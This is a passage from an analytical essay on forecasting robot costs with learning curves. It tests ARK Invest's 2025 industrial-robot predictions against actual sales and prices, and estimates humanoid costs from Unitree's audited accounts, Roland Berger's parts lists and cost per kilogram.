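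On the other scale, customisation, a standardised product is the same everywhere, a mass-customised one adapts a common platform, and a customised one needs a new design for each site. Solar panels are simple and standardised, the most favourable combination, while nuclear plants are complex and customised, the least favourable. Much of the knowledge behind a highly customised technology can quickly become obsolete in a new setting, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), a summary from Malhotra's university.

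Schmidt thinks the grid can show whether a technology's learning rate is likely to be 10–12% or 20–25%, but he doesn't think it can distinguish 12% from 15%. After ten doublings of cumulative production, the cost is about three times as high at a 10% rate as at a 20% rate.

Malhotra and Schmidt built the grid from technologies whose learning rates they already knew, so its fit to those technologies is only weak evidence that it will be accurate for new ones. Its ratings also depend on judgement, like the "new design" scores that Prince criticised in spacecraft models. Military aircraft are hard to reconcile with the grid, because they are highly complex, yet wartime factories cut labour hours by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. Those factories made thousands of aircraft of nearly the same design, which suggests that repetition can offset much of the effect of complexity.

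Technologies can also become more standardised over time. Early wind turbines had many local designs, and manufacturers later developed common platforms with small adaptations. Malhotra warns that standardising too early can block better designs.

### Whose experience counts

*The structure of technological learning* also gives figures that illustrate the earlier point that a forecast depends on how widely experience spreads. Its main example is the proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolyser, which requires scarce metals such as platinum and iridium. The chemical industry has long used a different type, the alkaline electrolyser. Of the roughly 24 GW of electrolysers that exist, only about 1 GW is PEM.

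At a 20% learning rate, the cost of a PEM stack halves after 3.1 doublings of cumulative capacity. If PEM makers learn only from building PEM stacks, they need to reach about 9 GW, which costs about $3 billion. If both types share one learning curve, their combined capacity has to pass 200 GW, which costs about $60 billion.

The same choice arises with humanoid robots. Suppose a humanoid costs $50,000, makers have built 21,000, and they build ten million more. If only experience building humanoids lowers the cost, cumulative production doubles 8.9 times and the cost falls to $6,900. If the motors and gearboxes already benefit from experience with, say, five million similar machines, the same ten million robots add only 1.6 doublings and the cost falls to $35,100. Forecasters who start from the number of humanoids built so far assume that experience with similar machines doesn't lower the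 cost.

The electrolyser model treats learning in construction as mostly local because labour, permits and building rules differ between countries. Learning about stacks could also split between Chinese and Western suppliers if trade barriers separate them. Robot makers could face a similar split, and each region would then have to repeat some of the other's learning.

### Which past technologies resemble a robot

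No reference class fits humanoid robots exactly, and fusion power has the same problem. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners of a British fusion plant assembled a mixed class from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. The paper calls this the only practical approach for now, but notes that cost patterns may not transfer between such different fields.

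Todd's 20% learning rate is probably somewhat high for humanoids, even on the optimistic reading that they are products like cars or phones, with one model made in large numbers and differences between customers handled mostly in software. The rate comes from solar panels, which are less design-intensive than cars or wind turbines. By Schmidt's test, a humanoid is closer to a car than a phone, because changing one part affects many others. A heavier hand, for example, needs stronger motors in the elbow and shoulder, which drain the battery faster and change the robot's balance.

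In the pessimistic view, a humanoid is a complex machine that needs new grippers, safety equipment and engineering at each workplace. Nuclear construction is a better comparison for this adaptation work than for the robot itself, because each site has a different layout and often a new crew. A factory can build the same robot design thousands of times a year, so the comparison is too pessimistic for the machine.

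A forecaster can use a different class of technology for each part of a robot's cost, then combine the estimates in the component calculation. Batteries and standard motors can be forecast from the records of mass-produced components, and hands and special gearboxes from those of design-intensive machines. Adaptation and installation can be forecast from the records of site-built projects, with local learning.

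Several measurements would show which reading is closer to the truth:

| Measurement | If a humanoid is like a car | If it needs adapting at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parts identical for all customers | Nearly all | Many differ |
| Other parts that change when a maker upgrades one | Few | Many |
| Price of a robot with fixed strength, speed and working life | Falls steadily | Falls slowly or not at all |
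| Share of cost in slow-learning parts | Small and growing slowly | Large from the start |
| Engineering hours to start work at a new site | Fall quickly with each site | Stay roughly level |

The engineering hours would be the first data to become useful, because a maker needs only about a hundred sites to measure them. A hundred sites is 6.6 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, the hundredth site would take 23% as many hours as the first, and at 5% it would take 71%. That difference would be detectable even in very noisy data, provided the sites are comparable. If makers start with the easiest customers, the hours could stay level even while engineers are learning, and a record that ignored the difficulty of each site would make robots look harder to standardise than they are.

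## Industrial robots: the forecasts for 2025 and what happened

Factories have bought robots since the 1960s, so industrial robots have the long sales record that humanoids lack. A learning-curve forecast for industrial robots can also now be checked. *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017) predicted that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025 and that makers would sell 3.4 million that year, up from about 380,000 in 2017. Sam Korus is an analyst at ARK Invest, the source of the 50% learning rate that Forethought lists for robots.

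Makers sold about 600,000 robots in 2025, and the average price a year earlier was about $31,000.

### How ARK reached its numbers

Korus compared past robot production with past prices and found that prices had roughly halved with each doubling of cumulative output. *Industrial robot cost decline*, a blog post by the robotics company Inbolt, gives average prices that match his forecast: $46,000 in 2010, $27,000 in 2017 and a projected $10,856 in 2025. Korus also checked whether prices had fallen because makers accepted thinner margins. Prices had fallen by about half in a decade while the gross margins of listed robot companies stayed fairly stable, which suggests that costs had fallen too.

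He then estimated sales from how demand had responded to lower prices during the 2010s. He said demand had responded differently before 2000, when lower prices shrank the total value of the market.

ARK's price and sales forecasts were not quite consistent. Makers had built very roughly 3.8 million industrial robots by the end of 2017. If sales had climbed steadily to 3.4 million a year, they would have built another 12.6 million by the end of 2025. That is 2.1 doublings of cumulative production, and at ARK's 50% learning rate the price would have dropped from $27,000 to about $6,300, below the $11,000 that ARK forecast.

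Korus presented his forecast as a correction to one by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, which he said expected a price of about $24,000 in 2025. He objected that BCG assumed the price would stop falling once it reached the cost of materials, and that it ignored new manufacturing methods. He thought 3D printing could cut the use and weight of materials by up to 75%.

BCG's published forecast was for a whole robotic spot-welding installation, which includes more than the robot. The trade magazine Drives & Controls reports that BCG put the average cost in the United States at $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014, and expected it to fall another 22%, to $103,000, by 2025. Hedge Fund Alpha gives ARK's price for 2015 as $31,000, and a 22% cut brings that to $24,200. The $24,000 may therefore be BCG's percentage applied to ARK's starting price.

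### Prices and sales in 2025

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, publishes the standard count of robots. Its *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) put installations at 542,076 in 2024. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, reported that installations grew 11% to more than 600,000 in 2025 and forecast a 9% rise to 655,000 in 2026. The forecast implies about 601,000 installations in 2025.

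The International Federation of Robotics' releases give no average robot price, but dividing market value by units installed produces one. Its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued annual installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that figure covers 2024, the latest year with published data at the time, the average robot cost about $30,800.

| | ARK's forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
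| Robots sold | 3.4 million | about 601,000 in 2025 |
| Average price | under $11,000 | about $30,800 in 2024 |
| Value of sales | about $37 billion | $16.7 billion in 2024 |

The average price in 2025 can't have been close to the forecast of $11,000. For 601,000 robots to average that price, the market would have had to shrink to $6.6 billion in a year when unit sales rose.

BCG's forecast of $24,000 was much closer. In nominal dollars, it was 22% below the 2024 price of $30,800. US consumer prices rose about 28% between 2017 and 2024, so $30,800 was worth about $24,100 in 2017 dollars. If the forecast was meant in constant dollars, it was almost exactly right. The more cautious forecast, which allowed the price decline to slow, was more accurate than the one that extended a steep learning curve.

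Other forecasters also expected too much. The World Economic Forum's *Sales of industrial robots are surging* (2017) cited a forecast by the market research firm ABI Research that shipments could reach $45 billion in 2025, and the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management expected a market of $33.8 billion. Each forecast was at least twice the 2024 value. ARK's error in the value of sales was therefore ordinary, but its error in units was much larger because it expected such low prices per robot.

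### What an average price hides

The $30,800 average covers very different machines. *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021) analysed Japanese shipments by industry and task, and found that robots for measurement and inspection cost about 12 times as much as robots that tighten screws. ABI Research's *Collaborative Robot Average Selling Prices by Payload* reports that among collaborative robots, which work near people without a safety cage, models that lift 20 kg or more cost over twice as much as those that lift less than 5 kg. Prices also differ by region. World Economic Forum figures show that North American orders in early 2017 averaged about $50,000 a robot, while the worldwide average in ARK's series was $27,000.

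The mix of suppliers has changed too. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese makers installed 195,000 robots in China in 2025, 55% of the country's total and about a third of the world's. Suppose a Chinese robot costs $20,000 and a foreign one $36,000 (both prices are invented). If the Chinese share of world sales rises from 10% to 32%, the average price falls by 10%, from $34,400 to $30,900, even if no maker cuts its prices. Anyone fitting a learning curve to the averages would count that drop as learning.

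### Recomputing the learning rate

Calculating a learning rate requires the price and cumulative output at two dates, and for industrial robots all four numbers are uncertain. Annual sales add up to roughly 2.1 million robots built by the end of 2010, 3.8 million by the end of 2017 and 7.2 million by the end of 2024.

The first total includes all robots since the 1960s, but makers may have learned little from early robots that applies to current ones. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) describes how Japanese makers replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors and adopted numerical control around 1980. A forecaster could reasonably leave out the older machines and start from a smaller total. The table shows the learning rate for three starting totals, using ARK's prices up to 2017 and the federation's average for 2024. The two smaller totals are illustrative.

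| Robots counted as built by the end of 2010 | Learning rate, 2010–2017 ($46,000 to $27,000) | Learning rate, 2010–2024 ($46,000 to $30,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million | 46% | 20% |
| 1.0 million | 31% | 14% |
| 0.5 million | 22% | 11% |

The top left figure is close to ARK's 50%, so Korus's arithmetic is consistent with his own data. Adding seven more years cuts the rate by more than half. A smaller starting total also lowers the rate, because the same sales then produce more doublings. A learning rate therefore depends on the cumulative count used to calculate it. ARK's 50% came from an industry that had already built millions of machines. At that rate, a $100,000 humanoid would fall to about $98 after ten doublings.

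The 2017 price is the least reliable number in the table. The federation called $16.7 billion a record, so the roughly 380,000 robots sold in 2017 were worth at most that much, or about $44,000 each on average. The true average could be anywhere below that limit, but the prices North American buyers paid suggest it was well above the table's $27,000. Using $44,000 instead lowers the learning rate for 2010 to 2017 from 46% to 5% and gives a rate of 32% for 2017 to 2024. The rate for the whole period stays at 20% because it doesn't depend on the 2017 price.

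Exchange rates also distort the series, as they did for wind turbines. The yen fell from about 88 to the dollar in 2010 to about 112 in 2017. A Japanese robot whose price in yen never changed would have become 22% cheaper in dollars, about half of the 41% fall in ARK's series. Japan has long been a major exporter of robots, so the weaker yen probably caused some of the price decline that looked like learning.

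### Adjusting for quality

A price can also fall because the product got worse, or hold steady while the product improves. Japan has the best long record for separating changes in price from changes in quality. The Bank of Japan has published a quality-adjusted price index for industrial robots since 1990, which tracks the price of a robot with fixed features. Fujiwara and colleagues compared this index with unadjusted prices calculated from the Japan Robot Association's sales figures for 1990 to 2018. Dividing the unadjusted price by the adjusted one gives a measure of quality per robot.

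The adjusted index fell until 2010, by no more than about 40%, and then stayed almost flat. Cumulative robot output worldwide roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2010 and then doubled again. This implies a learning rate of at most about 20% before 2010 and close to zero afterwards.

Prices not adjusted for quality fell more slowly than adjusted prices in the 2000s, because quality per robot rose by about 1% a year on most of the measures that Fujiwara and colleagues tried. In the 2010s, quality per robot fell by an average of 1.2% or 2.9% a year, depending on the group of measures. Since the adjusted index was flat, unadjusted prices must have fallen at about the same pace, which adds up to between 9% and 21% over the eight years to 2018. World output doubled in that time, so the learning rate without quality adjustment was also between 9% and 21%.

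Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that cheaper, lower-quality robots were spreading. On this evidence, much of the fall in prices over the decade ARK extrapolated from came from buyers choosing simpler machines. A forecaster who extends this trend assumes that buyers will keep moving to simpler models, which they can do only up to a point.

The Bank does not disclose how it adjusts robot prices in the Japanese index. For the broader category of machinery that includes robots, it most often values an improvement by what the improvement cost to make. Better software costs almost nothing to copy, so an index built that way can miss it. Fujiwara and colleagues say their measure leaves out software advances that let a robot do more. The index also covers Japanese sales in yen, and Chinese makers may have learned faster.

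### Why the forecast failed

Makers built fewer robots than ARK expected, but that explains little of the error in its price forecast. Cumulative output rose from about 3.8 million to 7.2 million between 2017 and 2024, or 0.9 doublings. At a 50% learning rate, that should have cut the price from $27,000 to about $14,000, but the actual average was more than twice that. Even if output had doubled 2.1 times, as forecast, a 20% learning rate would have cut the price only to about $17,000.

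The rate was too high, and Korus had little data to estimate it from. Cumulative output less than doubled from 2010 to 2017, so a change in exchange rates or in the mix of robots could account for most of the slope. More data will arrive slowly. If installations reach the 806,000 a year that the federation expects in 2029 and keep growing at the same pace, cumulative output will not double from its 2025 level until about 2034.

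ARK's demand forecast would have been too optimistic even if the price had fallen as far as it predicted. For sales to rise ninefold while the price fell 60%, each 1% price cut had to raise sales by about 2.4%. Adachi and colleagues estimated that in Japan from 1978 to 2017, a 1% lower price raised robot adoption by 1.54%. At that rate, a fall from $27,000 to $11,000 would have increased sales about fourfold, to 1.5 million.

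Even 1.54 may be too high for a forecast of total sales. Adachi and colleagues compared industries with each other and removed any trend common to all of them, so their estimate shows that industries whose robots became cheaper bought more than the rest. Robot prices in Japan kept falling after 1990, most steadily for welding robots, but the stock of robots per worker levelled off and then declined.

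An error in the learning rate also distorts the sales forecast. If b is the learning curve's exponent and e is the percentage rise in sales from a 1% price cut, a 1% rise in cumulative output lowers the price by b% and raises annual sales by b × e%. When b × e is greater than 1, sales grow faster in percentage terms than cumulative output, and growth accelerates. When it is less than 1, growth slows unless something else drives demand. A 50% learning rate gives b = 1, and with ARK's implied e the product is 2.4, which produces explosive growth. A 20% learning rate gives b = 0.32, and with the Japanese estimate of e the product is 0.5, which produces gradual expansion.

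The robot is also only part of what a factory pays for, along with other equipment, engineering and programming. If the robot in BCG's $133,000 welding installation cost $31,000, the price drop ARK forecast would have saved the buyer $20,000, or 15% of the total. BCG also expected the performance of robot systems to improve by around 5% a year, according to the trade publication The Robot Report, so the cost of the work would fall faster than the price of the installation.

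Sales since 2017 have followed factory investment and government policy more closely than price. In 2025, installations rose 20% in China and 12% in the United States but fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany, though robot prices are unlikely to have moved in such different directions. Brazil's car industry installed more than three times as many robots as the year before, which the federation attributes mostly to new investment by Chinese carmakers. The federation's president credits China's growth to a ten-year national robotics strategy.

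### ARK's later position

ARK's original post, which Knab republished, forecast that robot prices would fall by roughly 65%. The first revision, in January 2019, reduced that to 50–60% because robots had become cheaper since the original starting year, but it still forecast a price under $11,000 for 2025.

In a newsletter later in 2019, ARK Invest suggested that its forecast might be too cautious. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had said they could build a two-armed robot for $5,000, compared with $25,000 for Baxter, a robot that Rethink Robotics launched in 2012. ARK calculated a cost decline of 20% a year from the two figures. But it was comparing the expected cost of a research design with the selling price of a commercial product, so the $5,000 figure leaves out much of what a company must charge for.

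ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) still put the cost decline at 50% for every doubling, beside a chart of prices and sales up to 2022. Its strongest argument was that robots that pick up and place items had become 33 times faster in seven years and more than twice as fast as people. If a robot's price stays the same while it does 33 times as much work, the cost of each item falls by 97%, far more than any price index shows.

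That gain is real for picking, but it came mainly from computer vision and deep learning, so it is weak evidence of how building more robots lowers their cost. It also didn't produce the forecast sales. Better picking doesn't help a welding robot that already works at the speed of the production line, and in 2025 the car industry was still China's second-largest buyer of robots.

ARK has since moved its case from industrial robots to general-purpose ones, including humanoids. In September 2024, it said the biggest question was how quickly AI software would enable humanlike performance. A 2026 presentation on Interactive Brokers' website describes a $26 trillion opportunity, split about equally between factories and homes. The factory half is based on the assumption that humanoids would double productivity and their makers would collect 35% of the gain.

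## What a humanoid robot costs by weight, by parts list and in company accounts

For most humanoid robots, outsiders know only an advertised price. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, is an exception because it had to publish audited accounts before selling shares to the public in August 2026. The accounts give average prices and production costs, which can be used to check estimates based on parts lists or weight.

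### Unitree's prices and costs

The share prospectus of Unitree (宇树科技), *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), gives the number sold, revenue in yuan and cost of sales in yuan for each type of robot. Dividing cost of sales by the number sold gives the unit cost.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Unit cost | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
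| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Robot dogs sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Unit cost | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Gross margin | 44% | 52% | 57% |

Gross margin is the share of the price left after unit cost. At the exchange rate in Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026), 666 yuan to $99.97, Unitree's average humanoid sold for about $25,000 in 2025 and cost about $9,200 to make. Todd's forecast reaches $10,700 only after ten doublings of output. Unitree's cost was already below that, but its robot is smaller and cannot do the work Todd had in mind.

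Unitree had sold 5 humanoids by the end of 2023 and 5,632 by the end of 2025, which is 10.1 doublings of cumulative output. Over that time the average price fell to 28.0% of its starting value and unit cost to 83.7%. The learning rates are

price: 1 − 0.280^(1/10.1) ≈ 12%

unit cost: 1 − 0.837^(1/10.1) ≈ 2%

Unitree earned about 520,000 yuan above unit cost on each robot in 2023 and about 105,000 in 2025, and that drop accounts for 97% of the fall in price. Price and unit cost can't both keep falling at their recent rates, because after a little over nine more doublings, at about 3.5 million humanoids, the price would drop below the cost of making the robot.

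### Which learning rate the accounts support

The 2% learning rate on cost is no more usable than the 12%, because both start from five machines. Unitree says that commercial humanoids were scarce in 2023 and that the price and margin on those five are not comparable with later years. Their unit cost is also a weak base, because the total for all five is only 366,000 yuan. If Unitree had counted another 100,000 yuan of work on them as production, the learning rate on cost would be 4%.

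Unit cost rose 9% in 2024, even though Unitree had begun selling the G1, a medium-sized humanoid that costs less to make than the full-size H1. The average H1 sold that year must therefore have cost more than 80,100 yuan to make, compared with 73,200 for the first five, which were an initial version. The later version may have been more expensive to build, or some of the early costs may have been counted as research spending.

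Starting from 2024 avoids this problem and gives learning rates of 11% on price and 7% on unit cost, over 3.8 doublings. But the mix of models sold also changed in that period, and the G1 quickly became the best seller. Suppose an H1 costs 150,000 yuan and a G1 costs 50,000 (both figures invented), and neither gets cheaper. If the G1's share of sales rises from 70% to 90%, the average cost falls from 80,000 to 60,000 yuan, almost exactly the fall Unitree reported. Unitree says it also saved money in production and purchasing, which is plausible, but an average over two models cannot show how much.

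Unitree made robot dogs before it made humanoids, and it sold more than 3,000 dogs in 2023 alone. According to the prospectus, humanoids share some parts with the dogs, which gave them a cost advantage from the beginning. Counting dogs and humanoids together leaves far fewer doublings and raises every learning rate. The last column of the table extends each learning rate for unit cost over ten more doublings, starting from $9,200.

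| First year | Robots counted | Doublings by end of 2025 | Learning rate on price | Learning rate on unit cost | Unit cost after ten more doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Humanoids | 10.1 | 12% | 2% | $7,700 |
| 2024 | Humanoids | 3.8 | 11% | 7% | $4,500 |
| 2023 | Humanoids and dogs | 3.6 | 29% | 5% | $5,600 |
| 2024 | Humanoids and dogs | 1.9 | 21% | 13% | $2,200 |

Ten more doublings would mean about 5.8 million humanoids in the first two rows and 40 million robots of both kinds in the last two. No row reaches a 20% learning rate on unit cost. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $990, close to the $1,000 Todd derived from the weight of a car.

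The 7% rate is probably the most defensible single figure, since it leaves out the five unusual machines and uses the same count of robots that forecasters use. But it comes from only two yearly averages, and by Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, a single yearly change gives very little information about the next ten years.

### What the robot dogs add

The robot dogs have a longer record than the humanoids and show the reverse pattern. Their unit cost fell faster than their price, so margins rose. Counting only sales since the start of 2023, their learning rate is 14% on unit cost and 7% on price. A forecaster who had only prices would have underestimated how fast the company's unit costs were falling for dogs and overestimated it for humanoids over the same years.

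Unitree has sold robot dogs since 2017, so the true starting total is higher. If it had sold 5,000 before 2023 (an invented number), the learning rates would be 20% on cost and 10% on price. The fall in cost slowed under either count. Without the extra 5,000, the learning rate on cost was 17% from 2023 to 2024 and 10% from 2024 to 2025. Part of the slowdown may come from the mix of models, which also shifted here, first towards the cheap Go2 consumer model and then towards larger industrial dogs.

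### Labour learns quickly but costs little

Wright's original learning curve described labour costs, and Unitree's accounts allow a rough test of it. The company assembles its robots mostly by hand, with many outsourced workers, and at the end of 2025 its machinery had a book value of only 11 million yuan ($1.7 million). Its direct labour cost per robot sold, counting robot dogs and humanoids together, was about 3,930 yuan in 2023, 2,760 in 2024 and 1,910 in 2025. That is a learning rate of 18% in both 2024 and 2025, close to the 20% of the wartime aircraft factories.

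The match may be partly luck, since some of the labour went into arms and sensors that Unitree sells separately, and humanoids presumably take longer to assemble than robot dogs. Even a perfect match would not help much, because direct labour was only 8% of Unitree's production cost in 2025. Factory overhead was 10% and materials were 82%, up from 73% a year earlier. Unitree says materials make up a larger share of the cost for humanoids than for its other products.

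An automated factory that needed no assembly workers would therefore cut the cost of a humanoid by 8% at most. Any further savings have to come from cheaper parts. Unitree spends about half of its materials money on mechanical parts, such as machined and die-cast pieces, and most of the rest on electronic components and electrical items such as batteries. Wang Xingxing, the company's founder and chief executive, told investors that Unitree keeps costs down by making its own core components and using larger orders to bargain with suppliers (郑, 2026, *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*).

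Bargaining can lower a price quickly at first, but it is a different process from learning. A supplier that gives up half its margin to win a large order cannot do so again at the next doubling of production.

### How far to trust the accounts

Unitree's figures are the best cost data on humanoids. An outside accounting firm audited the totals and gave them a clean opinion. However, Unitree had a reason to present its costs favourably, since it was raising about 6.1 billion yuan from investors (China Daily, *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*), and a company has some freedom in dividing shared costs among its products. If a tenth of the cost assigned to robot dogs belonged to humanoids, the unit cost of a humanoid would be 9% higher. An error of that size would matter for a learning rate measured over two years but not for an estimate of what the robot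 costs.

A more important limitation is that unit cost leaves out research and selling. In the first nine months of 2026, Unitree spent 14% of its revenue on research and 13% on selling, according to figures in 胡 (2026), *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*. To cover both at those shares of revenue, a robot's price has to be about 37% above its unit cost, before any profit. A forecast that a competitive market would bring the price to $9,200 is therefore too optimistic. These expenses could shrink as a share of revenue if sales grew a thousandfold, but in 2026 they were growing faster than sales.

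### What a parts list gives

A parts-list estimate can price a robot that no one has yet made in volume. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the management consultancy Roland Berger, has parts lists for two robots that it expects makers to sell in 2035. The advanced one is 165–180 cm tall and weighs 65–80 kg. The entry-level one is 120–140 cm tall, weighs 30–40 kg and has a limited range of tasks.

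| | Advanced | Entry-level |
|---|---|---|
| Body actuators | $4,000 | $1,265 |
| Hands | $1,400 | $333 |
| All other components | $5,600 | $2,300 |
| Total components | $11,000 | $3,900 |
| With assembly and supply chain | about $16,600 | about $5,900 |
| Expected price | $20,000–30,000 | $8,000–10,000 |

An actuator moves a joint and contains a motor, a gearbox and usually its own electronics and sensors. The other components include the frame, computer, cameras, battery and wiring. Roland Berger gives assembly and supply chain costs only for the whole market, where they equal about half the cost of components. The fifth row is calculated on the assumption that the same proportion holds for both robots.

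The study gives no production volume for its parts list, but its market totals imply one. Components for advanced robots total $165 billion, which at $11,000 per robot means 15 million robots a year. The entry-level total of $58 billion also implies about 15 million. Both totals come from Roland Berger's optimistic scenario of 30 million robots a year in 2035, compared with 10 million in its baseline.

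In both scenarios, body actuators cost the same per robot, about $2,600 on average. Roland Berger seems to have priced the parts once and multiplied by the number of robots. If actuators had a 20% learning rate and the optimistic scenario had three times the cumulative output, they would be 30% cheaper in that scenario. Its estimate of assembly costs does fall with volume, from about $4,500 to $3,800 a robot.

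Roland Berger's total for the market is also higher than its prices can explain. Even at the top of both price ranges, 15 million advanced and 15 million entry-level robots would sell for $600 billion, but the study's figure is $750 billion. The difference may be services, or the price and volume estimates may come from separate calculations. The study is more useful for estimating the cost of a single robot than the size of the market.

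Roland Berger's parts list implies a learning rate of about 6%, meaning that the cost of materials falls by about 6% each time cumulative production doubles. Unitree's materials cost about $7,500 per humanoid in 2025, using the 82% share for all its products. The closest match in Roland Berger's list, the entry-level robot, has $3,900 of components. The industry had built roughly 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, so reaching 30 million takes about ten and a half doublings. At a 20% learning rate, Unitree's materials would then cost about $725. The two robots are not identical, and Roland Berger's may be more capable, but the gap between $3,900 and $725 is large enough to show that its analysts do not expect robot parts to fall in cost as quickly as solar panels did.

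Todd's final figure for a full-size robot was $2,000, at a billion robots a year. That is five doublings beyond Roland Berger's 30 million. With a 20% learning rate over those doublings, the $11,000 of components would still cost about $3,600.

### Where parts lists can go wrong

Body actuators are the largest item on the list and the most uncertain. Roland Berger thinks that critical subsystems such as actuators must become 50% to 90% cheaper before humanoids can sell widely. If its $4,000 figure for body actuators already includes that saving, a comparable set costs between $8,000 and $40,000 now. Over ten doublings, a 50% cut requires a learning rate of 7% and a 90% cut requires 21%. That range includes both Unitree's record and Todd's assumption, so the disagreement is now about the cost of actuators, and the parts list doesn't settle it.

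Where the parts come from affects a robot's cost as much as its design does. Roland Berger reports that export controls and similar rules make critical components two to three times as expensive, and that 13 of these components may have to come from outside China. If the body actuators rose in price by that much, the components of an advanced robot would cost $15,000 to $19,000 instead of $11,000. The costs in Unitree's accounts are those of a company that buys and builds in China, so they may be a poor guide to the costs of an American or European maker.

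McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* gives a much higher cost, $150,000 to $500,000 for each of today's prototypes, and says this must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour in most industries. The low end of the prototype range is 16 times Unitree's unit cost. Much of that gap comes from differences between the machines. McKinsey describes Unitree's cheap humanoids as having limited safety features and "negligible payload capacity", and as suited to research and demonstrations.

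McKinsey expects savings mainly from redesign. It suggests giving robots only the joints and sensors that their first jobs need, sealing each joint's motor, gearbox and electronics into one standard unit, and removing brackets, connectors and cable. Phone makers made similar savings by putting dozens of components on a single chip. A parts list can show the savings from each change separately, which a learning curve cannot. A tenfold cost reduction, McKinsey's goal for makers, would take about 10 doublings at a 20% learning rate and about 32 at Unitree's 7%.

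Both consultancies sell advice to companies that are deciding whether to enter this market, so they benefit when clients see it as large and close. Roland Berger attributes its figures to interviews, desk research and its own model, so readers can't check the $4,000. Its forecast for small robots may be too high, despite the incentive to make robots look cheap, since Unitree was already selling one in 2026 for about half of Roland Berger's entry-level price for 2035.

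### Cost per kilogram

Unitree's average humanoid in 2025 was probably close to Roland Berger's entry-level size, because the medium-sized G1 made up most sales. It cost about $260 per kilogram to make if it weighed 35 kg, or about $200 if heavier H1s brought the average to 45 kg.

Unitree's prospectus compares the company with competitors including UBTech, a listed robot maker in Shenzhen, whose figures allow a rough cost estimate for full-size humanoids. UBTech sold 1,079 of them in 2025, and humanoids brought in 41.1% of its revenue of 2.0 billion yuan, or about 762,000 yuan ($114,000) per robot. That revenue may include software and installation. If humanoids earned the same gross margin as the rest of the company, 37.7%, each cost about $71,000.

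| Machine | Weight | Cost | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's car | 1,500 kg | $10,000 | $6.70 |
| Todd's robot, derived from the car | 80 kg | $1,000 | $12.50 |
| Roland Berger's entry-level robot, components only, 2035 | 30–40 kg | $3,900 | $98–130 |
| Roland Berger's advanced robot, components only, 2035 | 65–80 kg | $11,000 | $138–169 |
| Unitree's average humanoid, 2025 | 35 kg (assumed) | $9,200 | $260 |
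| UBTech's full-size humanoid, 2025 | 65–80 kg (assumed) | about $71,000 | $890–1,100 |

Unitree's cost per kilogram is about 21 times Todd's $12.50. At a 20% learning rate, closing that gap would take almost 14 doublings of cumulative production, or about 70 million Unitree humanoids. At 7% it would take 43 doublings, which is more robots than anyone could ever build. Some gap is expected because Todd's figure is for a mature industry, but the advanced robot in Roland Berger's forecast, with tens of millions of humanoids a year in production, still costs 11 to 14 times as much per kilogram as Todd's, not counting assembly.

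Most of a car's weight is in its body, engine, wheels and seats, which cost little per kilogram. A humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators, according to Roland Berger, and nearly half the component cost of the advanced robot is in the actuators and hands. Todd allowed for this by adding $1,000 for parts that control fine movement, not far below Roland Berger's $1,400 for hands. His estimate leaves out more in the rest of the body, where the actuators alone cost twice as much as his whole robot.

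A lighter robot can cost more, contrary to what a weight-based model would predict. To make limbs lighter, some designers use PEEK, a strong plastic that costs 5 to 10 times as much as ordinary industrial plastics. Prince warned of the same effect in spacecraft. Computing and touch sensors also add a lot of cost for very little weight. Roland Berger estimates that a robot needs more than 100 sensors in each hand to match a human sense of touch.

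Fitting the power law C = aW^b to Roland Berger's two robots shows how different the relationship is from the one for aircraft. The advanced robot weighs about 2.1 times as much as the entry-level one, and its components cost 2.8 times as much, so

b = ln 2.8 ÷ ln 2.1 ≈ 1.4

An exponent above 1 means that the heavier robot costs more per kilogram. For factory labour on aircraft, RAND found an exponent of 0.79. The heavier, advanced robot also has better hands, stronger motors and more computing, so two data points are not enough to separate the effect of weight from that of capability. A forecaster can still compare the results of different exponents. Scaling Unitree's $9,200 from 35 kg to 80 kg gives $17,700 with RAND's exponent, $21,000 if cost is proportional to weight, and about $29,000 with an exponent of 1.4.

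UBTech's $71,000 is far outside that range. Some of the difference must come from production volume, since Unitree sold about five times as many humanoids, and some from what each company includes in a sale. NASA's first commercial estimate for the Falcon 9 was also off by a factor of several, even though it used nearly the right weight.

Weight might become a useful guide to cost within one company's range of similar robots, once enough models exist. But two humanoid makers apparently differed about fourfold in cost per kilogram in 2025, so a single figure is almost useless for predicting a third maker's costs.

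### Prices and claims in 2026

At the August investor event, Wang gave a starting price of 85,000 yuan ($12,800) for the G1 and 29,900 yuan ($4,500) for the R1 Air, a smaller humanoid. Unitree received an average of 166,400 yuan per humanoid sold in 2025, almost twice the G1's starting price. Buyers evidently chose better-equipped versions or larger models. A learning curve that runs from the average price in one year to the cheapest advertised price in another would therefore mix two different measures of price.

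The price falls 95% from 2023 to the R1 Air, from 593,400 to 29,900 yuan, but most of that drop comes from comparing a full-size robot with a small one. A learning rate calculated from these two prices would be badly wrong.

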